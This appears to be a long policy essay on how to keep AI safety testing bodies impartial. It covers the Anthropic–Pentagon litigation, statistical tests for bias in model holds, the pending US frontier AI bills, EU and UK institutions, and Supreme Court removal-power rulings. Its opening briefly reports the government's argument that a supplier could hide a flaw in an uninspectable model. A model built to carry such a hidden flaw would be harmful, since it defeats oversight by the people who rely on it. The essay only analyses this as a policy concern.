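The government says Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, not its opinions, destroyed the Pentagon's trust. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a supplier that disagreed with a military operation could in theory hide a flaw in the next version. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. After Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, Michael called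 her decision "a disgrace" and alleged dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Refusing to buy a model with restrictions attached is a policy choice. In her view, the government went too far when it also banned Anthropic from all federal work and from dealings with military contractors.

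On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It held, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read the law as covering "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier could pose a risk without any bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who work by deception.

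Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the statutes. The older law, which Lin applied, refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person". The judges also disagreed about which cases are alike. If a supplier's power to enforce limits on use is itself a security risk, Anthropic differed in a relevant way from competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms. But if enforcing such limits is ordinary contracting, little besides its public criticism distinguishes Anthropic from them.

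The D.C. Circuit also found no constitutional violation, but judges often defer to the government on national security, so a decision can survive in court and still show several signs of bias. The ruling does not explain why the contract negotiator assessed the risk, and the dates on the memos are still evidence of bias. On the public evidence, the breadth of the ban and the order of events strongly suggest that it was punishment. The narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems is easier to defend as policy.

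On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. For now Anthropic has won against the broader measures, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

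### What a record of holds can reveal

Someone judging whether a safety body is biased will rarely have its emails, so they may try counting its decisions instead. Suppose a body held 6 of the 10 models submitted by a company out of favor with the government (60%) and 6 of the 30 submitted by everyone else (20%).

To see how surprising this is, imagine that the holds have nothing to do with who made the models. Write "held" on 12 of 40 cards, shuffle them and deal 10 to the company. On average it will receive 3 held cards. The probability of receiving 6 or more is the number of hands with at least 6 held cards, divided by the number of all possible hands:

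P(6 or more) = [C(12,6)·C(28,4) + C(12,7)·C(28,3) + … + C(12,10)·C(28,0)] / C(40,10)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first term counts the hands with exactly 6 held cards. There are 924 ways to choose 6 of the 12 held cards and 20,475 ways to choose 4 of the other 28, and multiplying these gives 18,918,900 hands. All the terms add up to 21,706,828 hands out of a possible 847,660,528, so the probability is about 0.026, or 1 in 39. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

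Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this uneven 2.6% of the time, which is not the same as a 2.6% chance that the body is fair. The calculation assumes that the critic suspected this company before looking at the figures. If four companies had each submitted 10 models, the probability that at least one would receive 6 or more holds by chance would be about 10%, so a critic who picks out the worst-treated company afterwards has much weaker evidence.

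Even a pattern that chance cannot explain may have a cause other than bias. Suppose 16 of the 40 models have dangerous cyber skills and the disfavored company made eight of them.

| Models held | Disfavored company | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| With dangerous cyber skills | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Without them | 0 of 2 | 0 of 22 |
| All models | 6 of 10 | 6 of 30 |

The totals are the same as before, but the body has treated both groups identically. In each group, it held three quarters of the dangerous models and none of the rest. The company fares worse only because more of its models are dangerous. This defense works only if the danger ratings are honest, since a biased tester could wrongly rate the company's models as dangerous. The count also leaves out any bias in choosing which models to review.

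A young safety body will have far fewer cases. Suppose it has reviewed 8 models and held 3, including both of the disfavored company's models. There are 28 ways to pick 2 models out of 8, and in 3 of them both models are among those held. Chance alone would therefore produce this result, the worst possible for the company, with probability 3/28, or about 0.11. Even with 20 reviews and the same hold rates as in the first example, the probability is 0.13.

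Real decisions also tend to be made in groups. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order stopped two Anthropic models at once, and counting them as two separate holds would overstate the evidence. One order against one company provides no statistical evidence for or against favoritism.

A body might need years of decisions before its record could reveal bias, and a company could lose its market in that time. The safeguards therefore have to work within each decision. Before they see any results, staff can write down the threshold and the rival models they will use for comparison. Where practical, the people who score borderline answers should not know whose model produced them. Officials who are negotiating or quarreling with a company should have no part in assessing its risk, and the company should see the factual case against it before the decision takes effect. Anthropic could have quickly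 corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access, but it learned the basis for the designation only after it had sued.

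## Choosing the legal basis: executive order or statute

The legal basis for safeguards like these largely determines how long they last. A president can order testers to set their thresholds in advance, but can withdraw the order as soon as he dislikes a result. The same rule in a statute would bind him until Congress changed it.

### What a president can order alone

An executive order has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to issue it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A president has the most freedom when directing his own subordinates in the executive branch. He can tell agencies what to work on, move staff between offices, form committees and invite companies to cooperate.

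Executive Order 14409 consists almost entirely of instructions to federal agencies. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in "voluntary collaboration" with industry, and gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

An executive order can compel a private company only under a power that Congress has already granted. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense. The June 2026 hold on Anthropic's models took the form of an export control. Export law deals with foreigners' access to technology, which is probably why the department barred foreign nationals even though it was apparently worried about what the models could do in anyone's hands.

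Relying on powers from existing statutes also leaves gaps. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, but argued that it would take legislation to make every company accept them. A president also cannot create new fines without a statute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a June 2026 draft that would fine developers $1 million per violation.

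Offices and money also depend on Congress. Congress must establish by law any federal office with lasting legal powers, apart from a few that the Constitution creates. A president acting alone can only bring together people who already hold such offices, as Trump did with the Super Intelligence Force. A president also cannot fund new work with money that Congress has not provided. Executive Order 14409 applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. When agencies have to divert money from other work, their heads can quietly decide which parts of an order succeed.

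### The clause that keeps companies out of court

Under section 5(c), which uses standard wording, the order creates no "substantive or procedural" right that anyone could enforce in court against the government or its officials. An AI order that Trump signed in January 2025, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, ends with the same clause. The clause reflects the idea that an executive order is an instruction from a superior to his staff, so only the superior can complain when they disobey.

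The clause makes the order's promises to companies rather weak. A developer that volunteers a model is supposed to get confidentiality, protection of its intellectual property and a review of no more than 30 days. If the NSA kept the model for 60 days, or let a competitor learn how it worked, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. It would have to show that the agency had broken another law or a contract. The clause doesn't block those claims, which is why Anthropic could challenge the measures the Pentagon and other agencies took against it.

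The June hold shows how little protection an order can give. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, and a developer might have read that as a commitment. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department stopped two models. The department had not broken the order, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5(a) preserves every power that other laws give to a department. Even if it had, section 5(c) would have prevented Anthropic from suing over the violation.

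### Speed and easy correction

Executive orders can move quickly, which is an advantage in a field that changes as fast as AI. Trump abandoned a draft of Executive Order 14409 in May and signed a different version in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order's main deadlines fell within 60 days.

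A statute takes longer than an executive order, even when Congress moves quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. More than four months later, it was still not law. Even if it had passed at once, the regulator would have had 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans.

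A statute can also preserve a mistake. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it lets the regulator raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it. A president could quickly correct the same error in an executive order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar problem in the EU, where lawmakers scrambled to modify the AI Act to cover generative models before it had passed.

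Drafters who are limited to an executive order can still improve it. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that research centers under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the tests that the NSA now both designs and applies. It also proposed that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. A president could adopt much of this without new legislation because it builds on existing contracts and agencies. The research centers are protected from industry pressure because developers do not fund them, but they would be poorly placed to resist pressure from the Defense Department, since they depend on it for contracts.

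A president can change an executive order as easily for a bad reason as for a good one, because the legal procedure is the same and does not require him to explain the change. He can extend a test to cover biological weapons because the danger has grown, or drop the test because a supporter's model is about to fail.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

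| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines models or developers | Licensed outside organizations | Independent outside organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to impose a hold | For imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
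| Head of the regulator | Under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary (July text) | No details in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | No details in the sponsors' announcement |
| Status on December 5 | Revised version of a bill introduced in July | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act's institutional design is the easiest to examine because its July version sets out many of the procedures. One line in the definitions creates the regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "who shall be appointed by the Secretary", without specifying a term of office or grounds for dismissal. In US law, the power to appoint an official includes the power to dismiss them unless Congress provides otherwise, so the Commerce Secretary could remove the under secretary at will.

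*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The bill would have the Commerce Secretary appoint this one, so one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world would take office without a hearing. This may be an accident of drafting. In the bill's June forerunner, most of these duties belonged to the Center's director, whom the Secretary would also have appointed, and the drafters seem to have changed the title without changing the procedure.

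The under secretary would license independent verification organizations rather than test models herself. These outside bodies would assess whether very large developers manage catastrophic risks adequately. A developer is very large if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the Commerce Department would intervene directly only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

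This arrangement partly separates politicians from test results, since nobody in the department would score a model. The under secretary could still exert influence indirectly by threatening an assessor's license. The July text limits that power by requiring specific findings before she revokes a license, such as that the assessor misled the department or failed to follow its own plan. It also provides for expert panels to advise her. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but the licensing provisions do not address its ties to a party or an administration.

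The bill's rulemaking procedures are stronger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the under secretary's authority as "narrow" and subject to notice and comment. This means the agency must publish a draft rule, let anyone respond and explain its final choice, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored the law or the evidence. A change to the size thresholds could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. An official could still try to help a friendly company by raising a threshold just above its size, but would have to do so publicly.

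The bill would require large developers to post their safety plans online. However, according to PolicyRisk, the reports that assessors send to the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request federal records. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive certain reports.

The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a company may release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Licensing makes impartiality harder to protect because an official can keep a model off the market simply by not answering. Under the other bills, an official has to issue a decision to impose a hold, and the company can challenge that decision. A deadline after which silence counts as approval would solve this problem, but only if the regulator has enough staff to meet it.

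The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most detailed control. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Center could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Unless the final text requires the same limits for comparable companies, the Center would have a lot of room to favor some over others. The Commerce Secretary, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss at any time, would decide whether to block a release.

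The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the emergency power "targeted" and reserves it for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The timing is a concern, however, because the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. During that period, the secretary could stop a model before the regulator had decided what counts as safe. The delay may be unavoidable for the standards, but Congress could at least require published reasons for an emergency order from the first day.

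Neither the announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison specifies a term of office, a rule on dismissal or a budget for the regulator's head. The announcement promises "due process" but does not describe an appeals process. By default, a company could challenge a final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of federal agencies.

The June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act was a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have established the Center by law, under a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. It would also have provided $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. That is ten times the Center's regular budget. The July version of the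 FRONTIER Act does not mention the Center. If it passed in that form, the government's experienced testers could remain in an office without a statute while a new office gained the legal powers. A separate draft from the House Science Committee (2026) contemplates a study of whether to make the Center an agency within the Commerce Department.

None of the three bills is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its original lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act's introduction on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. A law that restrains the president also needs his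 signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. This is one reason legislators may accept a bill that gives the regulator's head no protection against dismissal.

### Britain's institute inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute is a unit of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Ministers did not need one to create it, because British law generally lets the government do what any private person may do, such as hire researchers and sign agreements, unless Parliament has forbidden it. But without a statute, the institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. It has no formal appeals process because it makes no binding decisions that a company would need to appeal.

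Legally, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute act on behalf of the minister, who can change their priorities, hold back a report or close the institute. But the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives them some protection. It requires the government to recruit most civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, and to maintain a code obliging them to be objective and impartial. A minister can therefore redirect the institute much more easily than fill it with supporters. Countries unwilling to pass an AI law can still protect testers through the general law on public employees.

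The British model suits a body that only tests and advises. It would be a poor basis for holds, because ministers would first need a law allowing them to impose one, and Parliament would then have to decide who should use the power and under what conditions.

### The EU AI Office

The EU created its AI Office by administrative decision and later gave it a role under a statute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office in January 2024 inside one of its own departments. Later that year the EU adopted the AI Act, which gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models that it exercises through the Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act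 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. The Commission selects the members, but they may not take instructions from anyone in carrying out their duties. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Office a formal alert with their reasons. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but the alert would make it difficult for the Commission to deny later that it had been warned.

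Companies also have enforceable rights. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. A provider can ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, and the courts can change the amount of a fine.

The European Commission is a political body. National governments propose its members, the European Parliament approves them, and the 27 commissioners who rule on companies also write legislation and negotiate trade agreements. The head of the AI Office is an official who works under them and has no separate legal status. In September 2025, according to press reports, the trade commissioner held up a planned antitrust fine on Google while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. A safety ruling on an American model could be delayed for the same reason.

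Defenders of the arrangement answer that the Commission's politics are unusually dispersed. Commissioners come from different countries and parties. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and no national leader can dismiss them. The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and companies regularly challenge those decisions in court. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days after the reported delay.

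The reply is a convincing answer to the fear that one leader will use the Office to punish a personal enemy, but it is less convincing when the Commission as a whole wants to avoid a quarrel, for example with the United States over trade. Courts are much better at undoing a decision than at forcing officials to make one, so people endangered by a model that the Commission has treated too leniently lack the clear remedy available to a company it has treated too harshly. The main safeguard against such leniency is the scientific panel, which can only advise.

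### What a statute adds when the head can be dismissed

Suppose a president fires the head of a safety body for refusing to clear a supporter's model. If the body is based on an executive order, the president and a more compliant successor can change the threshold, cancel the test and stop publication within a day. Under a well-written statute, the successor has the same duties as the old head. She must apply the existing threshold until she changes it through a public procedure, and the courts can overturn a decision that ignores the law.

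How much protection a statute gives depends on its wording. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree widely about that balance for almost any model, so a compliant official could usually find an argument for the answer the president wanted. A rule that requires testers to apply the same published tests to every model above a stated size leaves that official much less discretion and gives a court something definite to check.

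A statute cannot make a government staff an office properly, as the decline of CISA shows. It also does not always add power. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Because a statute is hard to repeal, a weak one could block better rules for years.

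The greater danger for impartiality is a statute that grants a strong power with little guidance on its use. A president who can dismiss the body's head at will would then have a clearer legal right to stop a company's model than he has today. If Congress cannot or will not protect the head from dismissal, it should tie the power to impose a hold to written criteria, published reasons and court review, all taking effect on the same day as the power itself. Technical details such as test methods and computing thresholds can go into regulations, which the body can update in public without waiting for Congress.

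## Appointing, directing and removing the head

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made it unlikely that Congress can protect the head of a powerful AI safety body from dismissal. It ruled, six to three, that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, whenever he likes. It also ruled, five to four, that he may not do this to governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Anyone designing a safety body needs to know which ruling would apply to it and what Congress can still do about its leadership.

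### Why the FTC lost its protection

By law, the FTC has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president could also remove them only for cause. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and said only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

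Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so he needs officers, who use his power when they enforce the law. If he could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes, and the country would in effect have several executives. Roberts therefore concluded that the power to dismiss officers at will follows from having one president, even though the Constitution never mentions that power.

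Roberts also relied on early practice. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new executive departments, and chose wording that assumed the president already had this power. In 1926 the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster.

Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court unanimously ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative", meaning that the agency mostly assisted the courts and Congress and exercised no executive power. Roberts called this description "almost fictional". Later decisions had treated both rule-writing and law enforcement as executive, and in 2020 the Court had refused to let Congress protect the sole director of a consumer finance agency from removal. Roberts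 wrote that all that remained of the 1935 decision was the idea that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the president's control, and the Court overruled anything beyond that.

The Court based its decision on three of the FTC's powers. The agency writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them itself, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. Roberts wrote that an agency generally exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties.

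The majority left open whether Congress may protect from removal the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that governs ordinary federal courts. It also did not rule on inferior officers or civil servants. In 1886 the Court let Congress protect an inferior officer whom a department head had appointed, and that precedent still stands. But at oral argument the government accepted that its own reasoning extends to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants.

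These open questions matter to a safety body because civil servants do most of its testing. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that a 2026 regulation had put tens of thousands more federal jobs into a policy-related category that lacks the usual protection against dismissal. A senior evaluator who advises on safety thresholds could end up in that category.

### The case for presidential control

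The majority's argument is largely about whom voters can blame. Suppose an independent commission holds back a model that would have helped hospitals, or clears one that criminals use to shut down a power grid. The president can truthfully say that he had no power to overrule the commissioners, and they never face an election, so angry voters have nobody to punish. If the president can dismiss the commissioners, voters can hold him responsible for what they decide. Alexander Hamilton made the same point in the 1780s, warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

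Independence from the president may also fail to produce neutral experts. The Supreme Court argued that agencies which need not please the president often become more obedient to Congress, and Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, in support. Gorsuch gave the example of Humphrey himself, a former congressman who seems to have owed his FTC job mainly to party loyalty, and who had close ties to timber interests that the agency had investigated. For-cause protection would have kept him in office against the wishes of a newly elected president. It could make an AI commissioner with friends at a frontier developer just as hard to remove.

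The argument is even stronger for a body that can impose holds. An official with a seven-year term and for-cause protection could keep stopping frontier models for years after voters had rejected the president who chose her. Slaughter's lawyers suggested that courts could prevent abuse by upholding only "reasonable" protections. Roberts replied that Congress could then take most of the Justice Department, and the Commerce Department too, out of the president's control.

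### The dissent and Gorsuch's warning

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the Constitution, which mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, left the matter to Congress and the president. During the ratification debates, Hamilton had assured readers that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton regarded removal as part of the executive power. Sotomayor gave more weight to later history. Congress created the first modern independent commission in 1887 and dozens more afterwards, and the presidents of the time hardly objected.

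Sotomayor agreed that accountability matters but saw it as one of several values, along with stability and impartial treatment. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for neglecting the job. The agency's priorities had shifted under each of the last four presidents. In her view, the protections against removal stopped a president from using such agencies against his enemies or to do favors for his friends.

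Sotomayor's argument is stronger than Roberts' for rulings about particular companies. Voters can judge a president's general attitude to AI risk, but they are unlikely to vote him out because someone moved a test threshold to help a donor. Roberts' account of blame also works only when the public can see what happened, and voters may never find out if the test results are secret.

Gorsuch joined the majority but shared part of this concern. Congress gave independent agencies the power to write binding rules and judge disputes, quite possibly because it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control these agencies, and Gorsuch pointed out that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution that relies on a third. Congress cannot easily take these powers back, because a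 president can veto the attempt.

He would have courts limit how much lawmaking power Congress may give to agencies and require clear authority for extraordinary regulation. No other justice joined his opinion, but anyone drafting an AI law should take it seriously. A statute that let an official hold any model she considered dangerous would invite a challenge on these grounds. Precise criteria for a hold would help the law survive in court and protect companies from favoritism.

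### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On August 20, 2025, a federal housing official publicly accused Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, of mortgage fraud. Within half an hour, President Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had ever tried before to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

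Roberts again wrote for the majority, this time joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in Slaughter's case. He relied on the historical example of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 under directors who answered only to private shareholders. Hamilton had feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would destroy the bank's credit. Congress gave a second bank similar independence in 1816, and Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to both banks. The government argued that courts could not review Trump's decision to remove Cook, that he had sufficient cause in any event, and that she was not entitled to stay in office while she sued. It had not challenged the protection against removal without cause.

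Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Under a rule the Court stated in 1901, an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts held that the government owed Cook at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. An exchange of letters could be enough, but Trump's social media post was not. The majority also said that "cause" must be substantial, since otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext. It did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether Trump could eventually remove her.

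Hamilton's concern about credit applies to safety testing too, since people have little reason to trust a good result if they suspect that politicians arranged it. That argument probably won't persuade a court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for comparable founding-era institutions when it considers other protections, and it would be hard to find one for an AI regulator. The Federal Reserve exception itself may not be stable. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, and Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should receive such treatment.

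### Which safety bodies exercise executive power

A body that licenses or holds frontier models almost certainly exercises executive power, because it uses authority from Congress to tell a private company what it may sell. Replacing the single head with a commission would not help, since the FTC is a commission. The current bills in Congress do not try to protect the regulator's head.

A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better claim to independence. The best authority for this is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which concerned the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen some of the commission's members, and the Supreme Court ruled that a commission formed this way could not enforce the law but could keep "investigative and informative powers" of the kind Congress might give one of its own committees. Roberts cited this distinction in Slaughter's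 case and added that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions.

| What the safety body does | Executive power? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models that are public or that developers volunteer, and reports to Congress | Probably not | It informs others and binds nobody |
| Demands access to a model and sues a developer that refuses | Probably | Choosing whether to sue is a form of enforcement |
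| Sets the score above which a company has legal duties | Probably | It fills in the details of a binding law |
| Licenses, fines or holds | Almost certainly | It applies the law directly to a company |

Even the top row is uncertain. *Buckley* was about who may appoint officials, and the Court has not decided whether Congress can protect the head of a modern testing body from dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president, which makes protection hard to defend for an office like the Center, inside a department the president runs. A president would also have a strong argument against protection if a law automatically blocked a release after a failing score, because the testers would then be deciding what a company could sell.

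Congress could avoid much of this risk by placing a purely investigative body outside the executive branch. But the body would then depend on another branch for the classified information its testers need to work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it might lose the political backing that encourages developers to share models early. It would be most useful alongside a regulator under presidential control. The president could reject the body's findings but not order it to change them.

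### Direction without dismissal

Trump had tightened his control over independent agencies well before the Court ruled. On February 18, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. Since 1981, presidents had required ordinary executive agencies to send major draft rules to a White House office for review but had generally exempted the independent commissions. The order ended most of that exemption. It also required the White House budget director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and to review the agencies' spending. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks.

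The order also makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of law binding on everyone in the executive branch. No employee may present a different reading as the government's position without permission. This helps prevent two agencies from telling the same company that a law means opposite things, but it also lets the White House influence individual cases without dismissing anyone.

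Suppose a statute allows a hold only when a model presents an "imminent" risk. A safety body would have to send the White House any major draft rule defining that word, which is reasonable because the definition sets policy. A hold on one company's model would not go through this review because it is not a rule. But if the attorney general announced a new reading of "imminent" while the case was pending, the body would have to follow it. The order does not authorize anyone to change a test score, but a narrow reading of the law could make the score irrelevant.

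Congress can reduce this risk by defining such terms in the statute and by requiring the White House to put any legal instruction about a pending case in writing. Courts are another check, because judges interpret statutes for themselves. But they can correct a mistaken reading only if someone brings a case, and companies rarely sue over a decision in their favor.

### Appointees and career managers

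Political scientist David Lewis tested whether programs do worse under political appointees. He drew on the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire that George W. Bush's administration used to grade federal programs on their purpose, planning, management and results. According to Vanderbilt University (2019), examiners at the White House budget office worked with agency officials to grade 98% of federal programs between 2002 and 2008.

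In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis compared the scores of programs run by politically appointed bureau chiefs with those of programs run by career civil servants. His sample covered more than 600 programs and 242 managers, according to a Washington Post article quoted in ThinkProgress' *In Praise of Bureacrats*. The appointees' programs scored systematically lower. Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005), which covered an early version of the study, reported that the appointees had more education and more varied careers, but that this did not make them better managers. Experience in the agency and long service in government were associated with higher scores.

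Nick Gallo and Lewis later examined 1,016 programs in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, separating appointees who came from the president's campaign or party from other appointees. Programs under campaign and party appointees scored lower than those under other appointees or career executives, according to The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). Because the scores were open to doubt, Gallo and Lewis used a survey that asked federal officials how far PART scores reflected real differences between programs in their agencies. They then identified the programs whose scores looked reliable.

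The comparison is more credible because the grades came from the president's own budget office, which had little reason to mark down his appointees. Lewis discussed three of its remaining weaknesses in his *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"*. Some data were missing. Presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble, in which case the poor performance would have led to the appointment rather than resulted from it. And some appointees may want a program to fail because the president dislikes it.

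A larger limitation for a safety body is that PART measured how well managers ran programs, not whether they treated people fairly. A director's efficiency does not show whether they would slant a finding. The studies also cover only one administration, long before the present AI industry existed.

The most useful lesson is probably about turnover. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago attributes part of the problem to regular vacancies in appointed posts. It also reports the opposite complaint, that civil servants who are hard to fire have little incentive to work hard or respond to elected officials. Gallo and Lewis accepted that party appointees give a president political capital and arguably improve accountability.

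### What Congress can still require

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, even for an inferior officer. At a public hearing, senators can ask a nominee about ties to developers and whether the White House has sought promises about particular companies. The requirement also discourages dismissal, because the president must then get a successor confirmed. But senators friendly to the president may ask few questions, and the post may stay empty if the Senate is hostile or slow.

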